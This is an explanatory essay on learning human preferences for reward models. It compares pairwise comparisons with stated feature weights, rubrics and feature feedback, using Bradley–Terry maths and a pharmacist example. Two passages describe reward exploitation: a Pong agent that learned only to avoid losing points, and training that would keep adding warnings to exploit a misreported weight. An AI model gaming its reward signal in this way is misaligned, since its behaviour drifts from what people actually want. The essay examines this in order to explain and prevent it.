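# Learning Human Preferences from Fewer Judgements, and Whether Raters Know Their Own Criteria

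## Reward models and the ways of asking people what they want

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the behaviour of an AI system roughly as people would judge it. Developers need one because nobody has a formula for qualities such as helpfulness or good tone. They collect judgements from people, called raters, fit the reward model to those judgements, and then train the AI system to produce behaviour that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

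Raters usually compare two outputs and choose the better one. The developer learns which output they chose but not why, so training a reward model takes many comparisons. One way to reduce the number is to ask raters directly how much they care about qualities such as accuracy and brevity. How much this helps depends on how consistently raters apply their criteria and how accurately they can report them.

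### From choices to scores

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built the version of the method that later work draws on. They wanted to train AI systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games without a programmed score, and they ran three processes side by side. The AI system acts and its behaviour is recorded. A person watches pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip, marks a tie, or declares the pair incomparable, which excludes it from the training data. The reward model, a neural network, adjusts its scores to fit the choices so far. As the AI system learns to act in ways that score higher, its new behaviour supplies new clips.

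Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair, and each experiment with real people required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. In one case, a simulated hopping robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to make. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the reward model estimated their preferences for the rest.

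Turning choices into scores takes an assumption about how the two relate. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. On this model the chance of preferring one item rises with the difference between the two scores, along an S-shaped logistic curve. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two items:

P(A preferred to B) = exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

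An option has a 50% chance of being chosen if the scores are equal, 73% if it leads by one point, and 95% if it leads by three. Training then searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Each choice adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 0.05 for a choice the model rated at 95% and 3.0 for one it rated at 5%, so confident mistakes have the most influence on the fitted scores.

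Under the plain formula, errors vanish as the gap between items widens, but people misclick and lose concentration even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, so no predicted probability can exceed 95%.

Developers of chat assistants use the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model, with the score assigned to an answer given a prompt. The model is a fairly strong working assumption, and Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, doubts that human preferences fit it. A single number has to reflect honesty, tone, length and many other qualities, as well as the rater's culture and the layout of the screen. The theorem that justifies a single utility score also requires preferences to be complete and transitive, among other things, and Lambert notes that real preferences drift during labelling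 and change with how the question is framed.

### A score made of features

Inside a neural network the rater's criteria are nowhere to be seen. To ask about criteria, a developer needs a model in which they appear by name, and the simplest is linear. Choose some features, meaning describable properties of an item that may affect how people judge it, and let each have a feature weight, the amount that one unit of the feature adds to the score:

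reward = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used this linear score for choices among mushrooms and flights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) used it for the goals of an organ-allocation policy. In the transplant study, language models that also read the participants' written explanations predicted their choices no better than the linear score did, which is some evidence that the score suffices there. It will not suffice everywhere. Peng and colleagues give the example of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no view on bounciness, colour or size.

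The example used from here on is a pharmacist who rates an assistant's answers from 0 to 10 on each of four features: accuracy, clarity, brevity and caution. A user has asked whether ibuprofen is safe with blood-pressure tablets. Answer A is thorough and full of warnings, while answer B is shorter and a little less exact.

| Feature | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Weight × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
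| Accuracy | 0.6 | 9 | 7 | +1.2 |
| Clarity | 0.3 | 6 | 7 | −0.3 |
| Brevity | 0.2 | 3 | 7 | −0.8 |
| Caution | 0.1 | 8 | 5 | +0.3 |
| Total score | | 8.6 | 8.2 | +0.4 |

With a linear score, the Bradley–Terry formula needs only the differences between the two items on each feature k:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ wₖ(fₖ(A) − fₖ(B))))

The total difference of 0.4 gives the pharmacist a 60% chance of choosing A. If she does, her choice fits the weights in the table, but it would fit a rater who cares only about caution equally well. We can distinguish these explanations only by asking her about more pairs that combine the features differently.

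Revealed weights are the weights a developer estimates from a rater's choices or ratings. If the pharmacist saw many pairs of answers that differed only by two points of brevity and picked the shorter one 60% of the time, the natural logarithm of her odds (60 to 40) would be about 0.4, so her revealed weight on brevity would be about 0.2 per point. Stated weights are the weights she reports when asked. Self-knowledge here means how closely her stated weights match the weights that govern her judgements.

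A person who says that accuracy matters three times as much as brevity gives a ratio, but even if she knows her own criteria perfectly, the ratio doesn't show how consistently she acts on them. Multiplying all four weights by ten keeps the ratio and the ranking of answers the same but raises the chance that she chooses A from 60% to 98%. We can learn how consistent she is only by watching her choose.

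### Five kinds of question

| Kind of question | What it would ask the pharmacist | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Which answer is better? | The sign of the total difference, with noise |
| Comparison on one feature | Which answer is clearer? | How the two answers differ on clarity |
| Importance rating | How much does brevity matter to you, from 1 to 10? | A stated weight |
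| Reason in words | Why did you choose A? | Which features came to mind |
| Written rubric | What must a good answer contain, and how many points is each item worth? | Features and stated weights together |

A pairwise comparison demands the least of the rater, who only has to recognise the better of two answers. Lambert observes that people can reliably do this long before they could write the better answer themselves, and Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores. How long a comparison takes depends mostly on how much there is to read. Raters compared clips of a robot in a few seconds. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026), professional annotators needed just under a minute to compare two assistant replies in a short conversation. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang,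 Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), raters took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to compare long answers that they had to check against a source document.

Asking raters to compare two answers on one feature assumes that they can set everything else aside. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), for instance, raters marked on a five-point scale which of two answers they preferred given a single attribute of the user. Teachers who grade essays know this difficulty as the halo effect, in which their overall impression of an essay affects the mark they give on each criterion. Even when raters judge the feature alone, their answer doesn't show how much it matters to them, since the pharmacist may find B clearer and hardly care. Peng and colleagues also measured how long different types of question took, in a study of 36 people with twelve assigned to each type. People who judged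 features as well as whole items took significantly longer than those who judged only whole items. The third group, which did both and also wrote a description, did not take significantly longer, which is odd because they had the most to do. With twelve people in each group, individual differences may well explain this.

Of the five methods, the importance rating seems to yield the most for the least effort, but it relies on a strong assumption. Four questions cover four features, and the answers apply to every pair the pharmacist might see. However, she has to know what influences her choices, and she and the developer have to mean the same thing by a unit. "Brevity, 5 out of 10" is hard to interpret until someone settles whether a point of brevity is twenty words or two hundred. Experts also assigned weights when building the tests in *Xpertbench* (2026) and *PRBench* (2025). In *Xpertbench*,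 they weighted each criterion from 1 to 10, while in *PRBench* they used whole numbers from −10 to 10 so that a fault could subtract points. In both tests, the weights belong to criteria for one particular task rather than to general features such as brevity.

Estimates of how long raters take to explain a choice vary widely. In a study by He and colleagues, raters watched a replay of their own session and explained it aloud, which took 4.6 to 5.1 minutes per item, about five times as long as the judgement. CH-Wang and colleagues had raters mark passages they liked or disliked and tick reasons from a list as they read. This took 455 seconds in total, 9% more than the 419 seconds for the plain comparison. The gap makes sense because CH-Wang's raters already spent several minutes reading closely, and ticking a box is quicker than narrating. Using these reasons means assuming that people can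 tell what drove their choice. Peng and colleagues also assume that any feature a rater doesn't mention was irrelevant to the choice. If the pharmacist says "A is more accurate", their method gives brevity no weight, even though in the table it counted quite strongly in favour of the other answer.

A rubric is a list of criteria with points attached, and it usually amounts to a linear reward for one task. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026), twenty clinicians wrote rubrics for medical notes. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the tool being tested. A note's score is the weighted sum of the criteria it satisfies, divided by the sum of the weights. Most of the expense was the clinicians' time, and rubrics that a language model wrote for the same cases cost roughly a thousandth as much. The clinicians had first picked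 the best and worst of several notes, and a rubric counted as valid only if a language model applying it always scored the best note above the worst. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. The language model may have caused some of the failures, but the number of them hints at how hard it is to write down a judgement one has just made.

Longer rubrics take more work, and the human-written ones in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) average 10.4 criteria for a general prompt and 18.0 for an expert one. Applying a finished rubric by hand is also slow. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), attorneys took less than half as long to compare two pieces of legal work as to score work against a rubric that other lawyers had written. But a rubric can be reused: Shah and colleagues scored seven versions of their tool, over 216,000 pairings of note and rubric, without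 calling the clinicians back. Reuse helps only if the experts named in advance what makes work good, and Yang and colleagues doubt that experienced people can always do so.

### Inconsistency and systematic misreport

Suppose the pharmacist compares answers A and B on Monday and picks A, then sees the same pair on Thursday and picks B. This is inconsistency, where one rater answers the same question differently on different occasions. It is expected under the Bradley–Terry model, since her weights give B a four in ten chance of winning each comparison. More judgements would resolve it. A would win about sixty of a hundred independent comparisons, and the split would indicate how close the two answers are.

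Now suppose the developer asks how much brevity matters and she sincerely replies that it does not matter at all, although her choices imply a weight of 0.2. She would give the same answer on another day, so the average of a hundred replies would still be zero. Systematic misreport is this kind of error, in which stated weights are wrong in a consistent direction, and asking again does not correct it.

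Raters who are consistent and know their own criteria can still disagree, because they may weight those criteria differently. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. Differences in weighting could account for all of their disagreements.

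The weights revealed by a person's choices are also not a sure guide to what she wants. Lambert cites the economists Amartya Sen, who argued that choice and preference are different things, and Albert Hirschman, who noted that people have preferences about their own preferences. A hurried pharmacist may keep picking the longer answer because it looks thorough, and regret it when someone shows her the pattern. Her choices are the right standard for testing whether she knows how she judges, but they don't settle whether an assistant should copy those judgements.

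### Expert time and amplified error

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, against $25 for computing. Yang and colleagues value the attorneys' time behind their roughly 3,000 judgements at $48,500, with lawyers from partner firms at $1,000 an hour. That is about $16 a judgement, roughly two thousand times the Atari price. In medicine, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes how 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in the HealthBench test, and calls the cost of such work prohibitive. This matters for safety because mistakes in medical or legal answers can do serious harm, and few people are qualified to catch them. If each judgement costs that much, most of what an AI system does will be judged only by the reward model.

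The other reason is that training reinforces whatever behaviour the reward model scores highly, even where the reward model is wrong. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, their reward model for Pong sometimes captured only part of the goal. The player then learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly.

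Training could exploit a misreported weight in the same way. Suppose the assistant can add a warning that gains one point of caution and loses two of brevity. The answer gets worse by 0.3 under the pharmacist's actual judgement, but improves by 0.1 under her stated weights, which put brevity at zero. Training therefore favours adding the warning, and then another. In the Pong case, the remedy was to keep collecting comparisons while the system learned, so that people saw the strange new behaviour and marked it down. Raters usually give importance ratings and rubrics only once, before training starts, so they don't see the warnings accumulate unless the developer shows them the new answers.

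## How many judgements each way of asking needs in theory

Theorists assume that a rater rates options by a linear score, and count the judgements a developer needs to recover her weights. Asking her for the weights directly saves fairly few judgements if she never makes a mistake, but it can save many if her choices are noisy and the weights she reports are close to the true ones.

### A rater who never makes mistakes

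Suppose the pharmacist always picks the answer that scores higher on her weights. She gives accuracy 0.6 per point and brevity 0.2, so one point of accuracy is worth three points of brevity. A developer who knows only that this figure lies between zero and eight can find it by asking her about trades. She would give up a point of accuracy for four points of brevity but not for two, and at three she can't decide. Each answer halves the range in which the figure can lie, so three questions are enough.

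The same procedure works for the other weights. If the developer accepts an error of ε on a scale from zero to one, halving takes about log₂(1/ε) comparisons per weight, or d log₂(1/ε) for d weights.

Zilberstein and colleagues prove that no method of choosing comparisons can beat this rate of growth. Each comparison has three possible answers, since the rater can also declare a tie, so Q comparisons can produce at most 3^Q different sets of answers. To reach accuracy ε, the developer has to tell apart at least c(1/ε)^(d−1) weightings, where c is a constant that doesn't depend on ε. The exponent is d − 1 because only the ratios between the weights affect which item wins. If there are more weightings than sets of answers, two different weightings must lead to the same answers, and the developer's estimate will be too far from at least one of them. Success therefore requires

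3^Q ≥ c(1/ε)^(d−1)

and taking logarithms shows that Q has to grow at least in proportion to d log(1/ε). The unknown constant makes this a statement about growth, and a developer can't use it to budget for a study. Each extra decimal place of accuracy adds about two comparisons per weight to the minimum.

A rater who knew her d weights exactly could state them in answer to d questions. Finding them through comparisons that each halve the possible range of a weight takes about log₂(1/ε) times as many questions, where ε is the tolerance. At a tolerance of one part in twenty, each weight takes a little over four comparisons, so ten questions about weights would replace roughly forty comparisons.

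### Forty comparisons for six weights

Zilberstein and colleagues also designed a procedure for choosing comparisons and tested it on people. Each question showed two hypothetical results of a national heart-transplant policy, described by six figures such as the years of life gained per donor heart and the share of patients who survive a year on the waiting list. Participants chose one or said it was too close to call.

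The program keeps track of every weighting that fits the answers so far. For the next question, it takes a weighting from the middle of that set and builds two outcomes that this weighting scores equally. It makes them differ in the direction where the remaining weightings disagree most, so that either answer rules out a large part of the set.

This works less well at high precision, so the program changes method after 30 comparisons. It starts from millions of hypothetical outcomes, scaled so that a participant's favourite among them has the same proportions as her weights. It draws a small sample, has the participant rank the sample through comparisons, and removes every other outcome that the ranking shows to be worse than the sample's best. On average, each round removes at least half of the remaining outcomes. The only guarantee is that the expected number of comparisons grows no faster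 than roughly the square of d log(1/ε), well above the theoretical minimum.

The procedure did better in simulations than this guarantee suggests. With six weights, it needed about as few comparisons as attribute-wise binary search, a 2024 method by Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik whose guaranteed number of comparisons is close to the minimum. Random pairs did not reach the target accuracy within 250 comparisons. When some of the simulated answers were wrong, the new procedure's estimates had 30% less error than binary search's. This is plausible because binary search can discard the true value after one wrong answer.

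Twenty-six people from academic communities completed the survey, and they needed between 17 and 74 comparisons, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, which they did after about eight comparisons on average. Each participant then answered ten more questions about random pairs. The fitted weights predicted 75.8% of these answers, or 80.0% excluding those marked too close to call.

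If the participants had followed a linear score without error, the figure would have been close to 100%. The shortfall could come from inconsistency or from criteria that the score leaves out, and ten questions per person aren't enough to separate the two. But most of the errors were on close pairs. When the researchers didn't count errors on pairs whose fitted scores were within 0.1 of each other, accuracy rose to 93.6%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts roughly this pattern.

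On average, participants put 0.37 of their total weight on years of life gained and 0.28 on survival while waiting. The researchers trained an allocation policy on the average weights and tested it on simulated 2019 data. It achieved 95% of the best score possible with hindsight, against 66% for the current US policy. However, a rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life reached 92%, so most of the improvement did not depend on knowing the other five weights.

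### What a noisy comparison is worth

Real raters are least reliable on close pairs, the pairs that halving relies on. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the pharmacist is equally likely to give either reply to the third trade above, and her replies to slightly better or worse trades are not much more informative, so the developer has to average over many answers. Halving the error then takes four times as many comparisons, whereas with a perfect rater it would take only about one more comparison per weight.

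Statisticians measure the value of an observation by its Fisher information, which is high when a small change in the unknown weights would noticeably change the chance of each answer. Stanford's *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, a set of course slides, gives the formula for one comparison under the Bradley–Terry model:

information = p(1 − p) x xᵀ

Here p is the chance that the rater prefers the first item, and x is the list of feature differences between the two items. xxᵀ is a d × d table of the products of every pair of differences.

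The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the rater is equally likely to choose either item. It falls to 0.20 when one item has a 73% chance of being chosen and to 0.05 at 95%. For feature differences of a given size, an evenly balanced choice therefore gives about five times as much information as one where the rater has a 95% chance of choosing one item. The best pairs have large differences that cancel out, such as one answer that is far more accurate and another that is far shorter. The transplant program applied this principle by building outcomes that its current estimate scored equally.

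A standard result, the Cramér–Rao bound, converts information into error. If an estimate is right on average, its variance can't be smaller than the inverse of the total information. To apply the bound, measure each feature in units such that the difference between the two items in a random pair has a standard deviation of one. Assume also that differences on separate features are uncorrelated. The average of xxᵀ is then a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since p(1 − p) is never more than a quarter, n comparisons provide at most n/4 units of information about each weight, and the variance of each estimated weight is at least 4/n. Adding up over d weights gives

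total squared error ≥ 4d/n

Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, also give d/n as the best achievable rate in the general case, without specifying the constant. Choosing pairs well brings the error closer to 4d/n. Getting below 4d/n requires pairs whose features differ by more than those of random pairs.

In these units, a weight of 1 means a lead of one standard deviation on the feature raises an item's chance of being chosen from 50% to 73%. The total squared error also equals the average squared error in the predicted score difference between two randomly paired items, so it measures how well the weights would work in a reward model.

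### When asking for weights pays

Now suppose the developer asks for each weight once, and the reports are right on average with a random error of variance τ². Their total squared error is dτ². The two methods are equally accurate when 4d/n = dτ², which gives

n = 4/τ²

The number of features cancels out. Each comparison gives some information about every weight, while a weight question covers only one, so with more features the developer has to ask more weight questions to match the same number of comparisons.

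With ten features and a τ of 0.2, the ten reports have a total squared error of 0.4. An error of 0.2 in one weight would shift a predicted 50% chance to 55%. The developer would need at least 100 comparisons to do as well as the reports. This is a minimum because 4d/n is the smallest error that comparisons could achieve, and most random pairs are not close calls.

Systematic misreporting quickly reduces the saving. If typical pairs of answers differ by two points of brevity, the pharmacist's weight of 0.2 per point becomes 0.4 in the new units, so she misreports it by 0.4 when she says that brevity doesn't matter. If she misreported all ten weights by that much, each would have a squared error of 0.04 from chance and 0.16 from the misreport, and the ten reports would be only as accurate as 20 comparisons.

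| Errors in ten stated weights | Total squared error | Comparisons needed to match, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Random error of 0.1 | 0.10 | 400 |
| Random error of 0.2 | 0.40 | 100 |
| Random error of 0.2 and a misreport of 0.4 on one weight | 0.56 | 71 |
| Random error of 0.2 and a misreport of 0.4 on every weight | 2.00 | 20 |
| The same errors, averaged over ten rounds of questions | 1.64 | 24 |
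| Random error of 0.63 | 4.00 | 10 |

If she misreports every weight by 0.4, a hundred weight questions match only about 24 comparisons, and repeating the questions would never raise that number above 25. Without the misreport, the same hundred questions would match 1,000 comparisons.

The last row shows the error at which weight questions stop saving time, if each takes as long as a comparison. This happens when 4/τ² equals d, or τ = 2/√d. The limit is 1.0 for four features, 0.63 for ten and 0.2 for a hundred, so reports must be more accurate when there are more features. If a comparison takes c times as long as a weight question, the limit rises to 2√(c/d), which favours weight questions in fields where raters must read for several minutes before they can choose.

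The value of a report also depends on how consistent the rater's choices are. Suppose each report is off by 20% of a typical weight. If the typical weight is 1, τ is 0.2 and the reports match at least 100 comparisons. A less consistent rater has smaller weights in these units. If hers are typically 0.5, τ is 0.1 and her reports match at least 400. Weight questions should therefore help most with people who choose erratically but describe their criteria well. There may not be many such people, since someone who chooses erratically may also be vague about why.

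The calculation is least reliable for small numbers of comparisons. The Cramér–Rao bound covers only estimates that are right on average, and a developer who assumes the weights are modest can beat it. If the true weights are around 0.5, guessing zero for all of them gives a squared error of 0.25 per weight, which is as good as the bound allows for 16 comparisons. A developer can also combine the two sources, giving more influence to the more precise one.

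### Careless answers

Misclicks and lapses of attention make comparisons less informative still. Suppose that a fraction f of all answers is flipped at random. If the rater would have preferred the first item with probability p, the developer now sees it win with probability

q = f + (1 − 2f)p

A change in the weights moves q by only (1 − 2f) times as much as it moves p. Fisher information depends on the square of the change in q divided by the variance of the answer. Near a tie, p and q are both about one half, so the variance stays at about a quarter and the information falls by a factor of (1 − 2f)².

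With a flip rate of 10%, the factor is 0.64, and the ten reports in the example match at least 156 comparisons instead of 100. At 25%, the factor is 0.25, and they match at least 400. Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would be right by chance, so this is a flip rate of 5% and a factor of 0.81. Only studies that ask a rater the same question twice can show the actual rate.

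Easy pairs lose even more information to flips. At a flip rate of 10%, a pair on which the rater would choose the better item 95% of the time keeps only a quarter of its information. A rare vote for the weaker item would be strong evidence that the weights are wrong if there were no flips, but at this flip rate it is probably a slip.

A constant flip rate f harms the halving method less than Bradley–Terry noise does. If the slips are independent, the developer can repeat each question and take the majority answer. This multiplies the number of comparisons by roughly 1/(1 − 2f)², but the number still grows only logarithmically. Under Bradley–Terry noise, repetition fails near a true tie because the majority answer is also close to a coin toss.

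### When only a few features matter

So far every feature has had a weight worth estimating. Yao and colleagues study the case in which only k of the d features matter, and the developer doesn't know which. Someone buying a phone might look at price, camera and interface and ignore hundreds of other specifications. They measure error as the average squared mistake in the predicted score differences, and prove that the best achievable rate falls from order d/n to order

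k log(d/k)/n

With 1,000 features of which ten matter, k log(d/k) is about 46, so the developer needs roughly a twentieth as many comparisons, ignoring constant factors. With ten features of which three matter, k log(d/k) is 3.6 instead of 10, and the constant factors could easily outweigh the difference.

The method that attains this rate fits a separate model to every possible set of k features. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from 1,000, which is too many to fit in practice. A practical alternative adds a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes most weights to zero. Yao and colleagues show that its error is of order k log(d)/n, which is nearly as good, under a condition on how the features vary together in the data. Without that condition, they can guarantee only an error of the order of the square root of k log(d)/n, which shrinks much more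 slowly as the number of comparisons grows.

This result reduces how much a developer gains by asking raters which features matter. If a rater correctly names the ten that do, only ten weights remain to estimate, and the error is of order 10/n. That is a hundredfold improvement on 1,000/n, but less than a fivefold improvement for a developer who already uses a method suited to sparse weights, which starts from about 46/n. But if the rater leaves out a feature that affects her choices, the developer fixes its weight at zero, and further comparisons can't correct the mistake.

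With language models, it may not be possible to ask raters about features at all. The features in Yao and colleagues' work are the internal numbers that the model produces just before its final layer. There are often thousands of them, and they have no names that a rater would recognise.

### Raters who point to a feature as they judge

A rater can also name a relevant feature while judging an item, with little extra work. The theorems about this kind of feedback concern sorting items into classes, so they apply to reward models only by analogy. They still show what a developer can gain from a named feature and how accurate the rater has to be.

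Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, consider a person who labels documents and highlights a telling word in each, such as "filibuster" in an article about politics. The learning program groups words into topics and must learn which topics indicate which label. Each highlighted word counts as a vote linking a topic to a label, and the program accepts a link once the topic has enough votes and a large enough share of them agree. With labels alone, finding an assignment of labels to topics that could have produced the data is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves it efficiently in every case. With highlighted words, the number of rounds grows only in proportion to P ln(Tk) if the useful topics are equally common, where P is the number of useful topics, T the number of all topics and k here the number of labels. For two labels, raising T from 100 to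 10,000 with P unchanged less than doubles the number of rounds.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions about the person. First, the highlights must not be systematically misleading. Poulis and Dasgupta define this to mean that, for some fixed λ, whenever the highlights select a useful topic, the right label accompanies it with probability at least 2λ and any given wrong label with probability at most λ/2. Second, the person must not consistently avoid any useful topic. Occasional stray highlights do no harm because the counts average them out. A rater who always cites accuracy when length actually sways her would violate both assumptions.

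Poulis and Dasgupta also study linear scores, which are closer to reward models. Training normally penalises large weights on all features equally, but they reduce the penalty on the features that people name. Their bound on the error improves substantially if the irrelevant features vary a lot, since those features add most of the noise. The bound still shrinks only with the square root of the number of labelled examples, so naming features lowers the error without changing how fast it falls as labels are added.

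*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) studied explanations that the teacher gives only when the program makes a mistake. For example, the program might classify a seahorse as a mammal because it resembles a horse. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and, unlike a horse, lives in water. This feature only has to separate the seahorse's group from the horse's, not all fish from all mammals.

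If the items fall into m such groups, the program makes at most m² mistakes, however many features there are. The program keeps at most one rule for each group, and every mistake either starts a new rule or adds a condition to an old one. Each added condition permanently excludes at least one other group from the rule, so no rule has more than m conditions. With at most m rules of at most m conditions each, the total is at most m² mistakes. If the teacher uses only k different features, the limit is km. In a test on 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features, the program made 14 mistakes before it classified all of them correctly. A computer simulated the teacher, picking a valid distinguishing feature at random each time.

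Dasgupta and Sabato showed in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) that a program can still learn in this setting if the teacher sometimes breaks the rules, with a limit on mistakes that again does not depend on the number of features. Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, allow any kind of teacher. They construct a problem that a program can learn after a single mistake if it receives feature explanations, but on which it may make unlimited mistakes with labels alone. They also prove that this advantage may not hold with an imperfect teacher. In ordinary learning from labels, if a program can learn from a perfect teacher after a finite number of mistakes, some method can also cope with an imperfect one, with extra mistakes that become a negligible share of all rounds. With feature explanations, this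 is true of some problems but not others, and Bar Oz and colleagues leave open what makes the difference.

### Features that the developer can measure and add up

All the calculations for linear scores assume that the developer knows the features and can measure them on every item. This was easy in the transplant study, where the researchers defined six numerical outcomes. For an assistant's answers, someone has to score accuracy and clarity, and the pharmacist may not mean the same thing by "clarity" as the person who scores it. Weights estimated from her choices are fitted to the developer's scores, so if the clarity scores have little to do with what she calls clear, their estimated weight will be small. If she stated a weight for clarity instead, the developer would apply it in full to scores that measure something else.

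The theory also assumes that the value a person places on an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. Zilberstein and colleagues drop this assumption and suppose only that more of a good feature never makes an outcome worse. They imagine two people who each accept an outcome only if it contains one of certain combinations of half the features. To find an outcome that satisfies both, a developer may have to search a number of combinations that grows exponentially with the number of features. With twenty features, there are already 184,756 combinations of ten. Asking these people for weights would not help, because they have none to report.

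Weight questions are more attractive, however, when features are correlated. Suppose that longer answers tend to be more accurate, so that differences in length and accuracy between paired answers have a correlation of 0.9. The developer then needs about five times as many comparisons to separate the two weights as if the features were uncorrelated, whereas a rater can comment on each feature directly. A reward model that confuses the two will still predict choices well on similar pairs, but it will fail once training produces answers that are long and inaccurate.

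### What ratios and choices leave open

Stated ratios do not determine the overall scale of the weights, which the calculation with τ = 0.2 treated as known. Even if the ratios are perfect, estimating the scale from a rater's choices with a standard error of 20% takes at least 57 comparisons. The best pairs for this differ in score by 2.4, so the rater chooses the better item about 92% of the time.

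Public consultations on US organ allocation ask participants which of two attributes, such as blood type and distance, matters more if all else is equal. The questions don't define the units being compared, and a sensible answer depends on how many miles are at stake. Zilberstein and colleagues object for a different reason, that the consultations ask people to design the rules for choosing patients when they should ask people what the rules ought to achieve.

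Pairwise comparisons show which answer to a prompt is better, but not how much the improvement matters compared with improvements on other prompts. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give an example with three prompts. One AI model corrects a dangerous medical error on the first prompt, while another has slightly better style on the other two. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, although the first model is far more valuable. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that uses only choices between answers can always find the model the developer would prefer.

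The Bradley–Terry model infers the size of an improvement from how often people choose it. This appears to solve the problem, but Whitfill and Slocum object that the model assigns the same size to fixing an obvious spelling mistake and to replacing dangerous medical advice with correct advice, because nearly everyone prefers the better answer in both cases. Preference datasets also usually contain only one judgement per pair, which isn't enough to calculate a frequency.

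A linear score with named features avoids part of the problem, because the same weights apply to every prompt and pairs that trade accuracy against style show the ratio between the two weights. This works only if a point of accuracy is worth the same in a question about drug interactions as in one about film trivia. If it isn't, the score also has to include the stakes of the prompt, which a general rating of accuracy's importance would not capture any more than comparisons do.

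Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace the worse answer with the better one, and collected over 25,000 such judgements. The raters said this took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing. A model trained on the amounts predicted the amounts for new pairs with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The first model was trained on the same kind of judgement it was tested on, so the result mainly shows that the amounts are not just noise. No money changed hands, so the raters only stated what they would pay, and they may have misreported it systematically.

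## Experiments that ask raters about features or reasons

Reward models usually learn more from each pair of items when raters also answer questions about features or explain their choices. But few experiments have measured how much extra time this takes, and most have used simulated raters or given real raters a list of criteria to apply.

Feature questions are older than reward models for chat assistants. Raghavan, Madani and Jones used them in 2006 to train text classifiers, programs that sort documents by topic. People labelled whole documents and also marked single words as relevant to a topic. Marking a word took much less time than labelling a document.

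### Asking which feature decided the choice

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, applied the idea to rewards, to learn how a person would like a self-driving car to drive. The reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance from other cars and distance from the centre of the lane. The person watched two simulated drives, chose the better one, and said which feature was most responsible for the difference.

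The program begins with many possible weightings and updates their probabilities after every answer, treating both the choice and the feature answer as evidence about the same weights. It models the choice with a logistic rule like the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that people answering the feature question are more likely to name a feature the more it contributes to the difference in score, whichever drive it favours. The program then picks the next pair whose answers should rule out the most weightings.

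Suppose the chance of naming a feature rises exponentially with the size of its contribution. In the earlier example, accuracy contributed 1.2 points to the difference between answers A and B, brevity 0.8, and clarity and caution 0.3 each. The pharmacist would then name accuracy 40% of the time, brevity 27%, and clarity and caution 16% each. If she names accuracy, this suggests accuracy has a large weight, but brevity may well have one too.

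Basu and colleagues first tested the method on simulated raters who never made mistakes. They drew 20 sets of true weights and allowed up to 40 questions. With feature questions, the program assigned more probability to the true weights and to similar ones than without them, and the driving it recommended was closer to the best possible.

To simulate realistic mistakes, the researchers estimated how consistently a few real people chose between drives. They measured consistency as the number that multiplies the score difference in the logistic formula. It averaged 1.6 when people only compared drives and 5.65 when they also answered feature questions. If two drives' scores differed by half a point, this increase would raise the share of correct choices from 69% to 94%.

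Having to give a reason may make people compare more carefully, and most participants thought it had. But when the program is going to ask about features, it also chooses pairs that differ on only a few features, which are easier to judge. Basu and colleagues then gave their simulated raters these two levels of consistency, so the feature method also benefited from more reliable comparisons. We can't tell from the simulation how much of the method's advantage came from the feature answers themselves.

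When the simulated raters named features more randomly, the advantage shrank towards zero. Letting them answer "I don't know" helped. In one example, the program gave weightings close to the true one a total probability of 0.8 after 40 questions, compared with 0.6 when raters had to name a feature every time. Unexpectedly, when the program also tried to predict these replies and choose its questions accordingly, it did about as badly as with comparisons alone.

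Ten students then taught the program their own driving preferences. Each answered 20 plain comparisons and 20 comparisons with a feature question, and the program learned a separate reward from each set. In ten new traffic situations, the students chose between two drives, one based on each reward. They picked the one based on feature questions 74% of the time.

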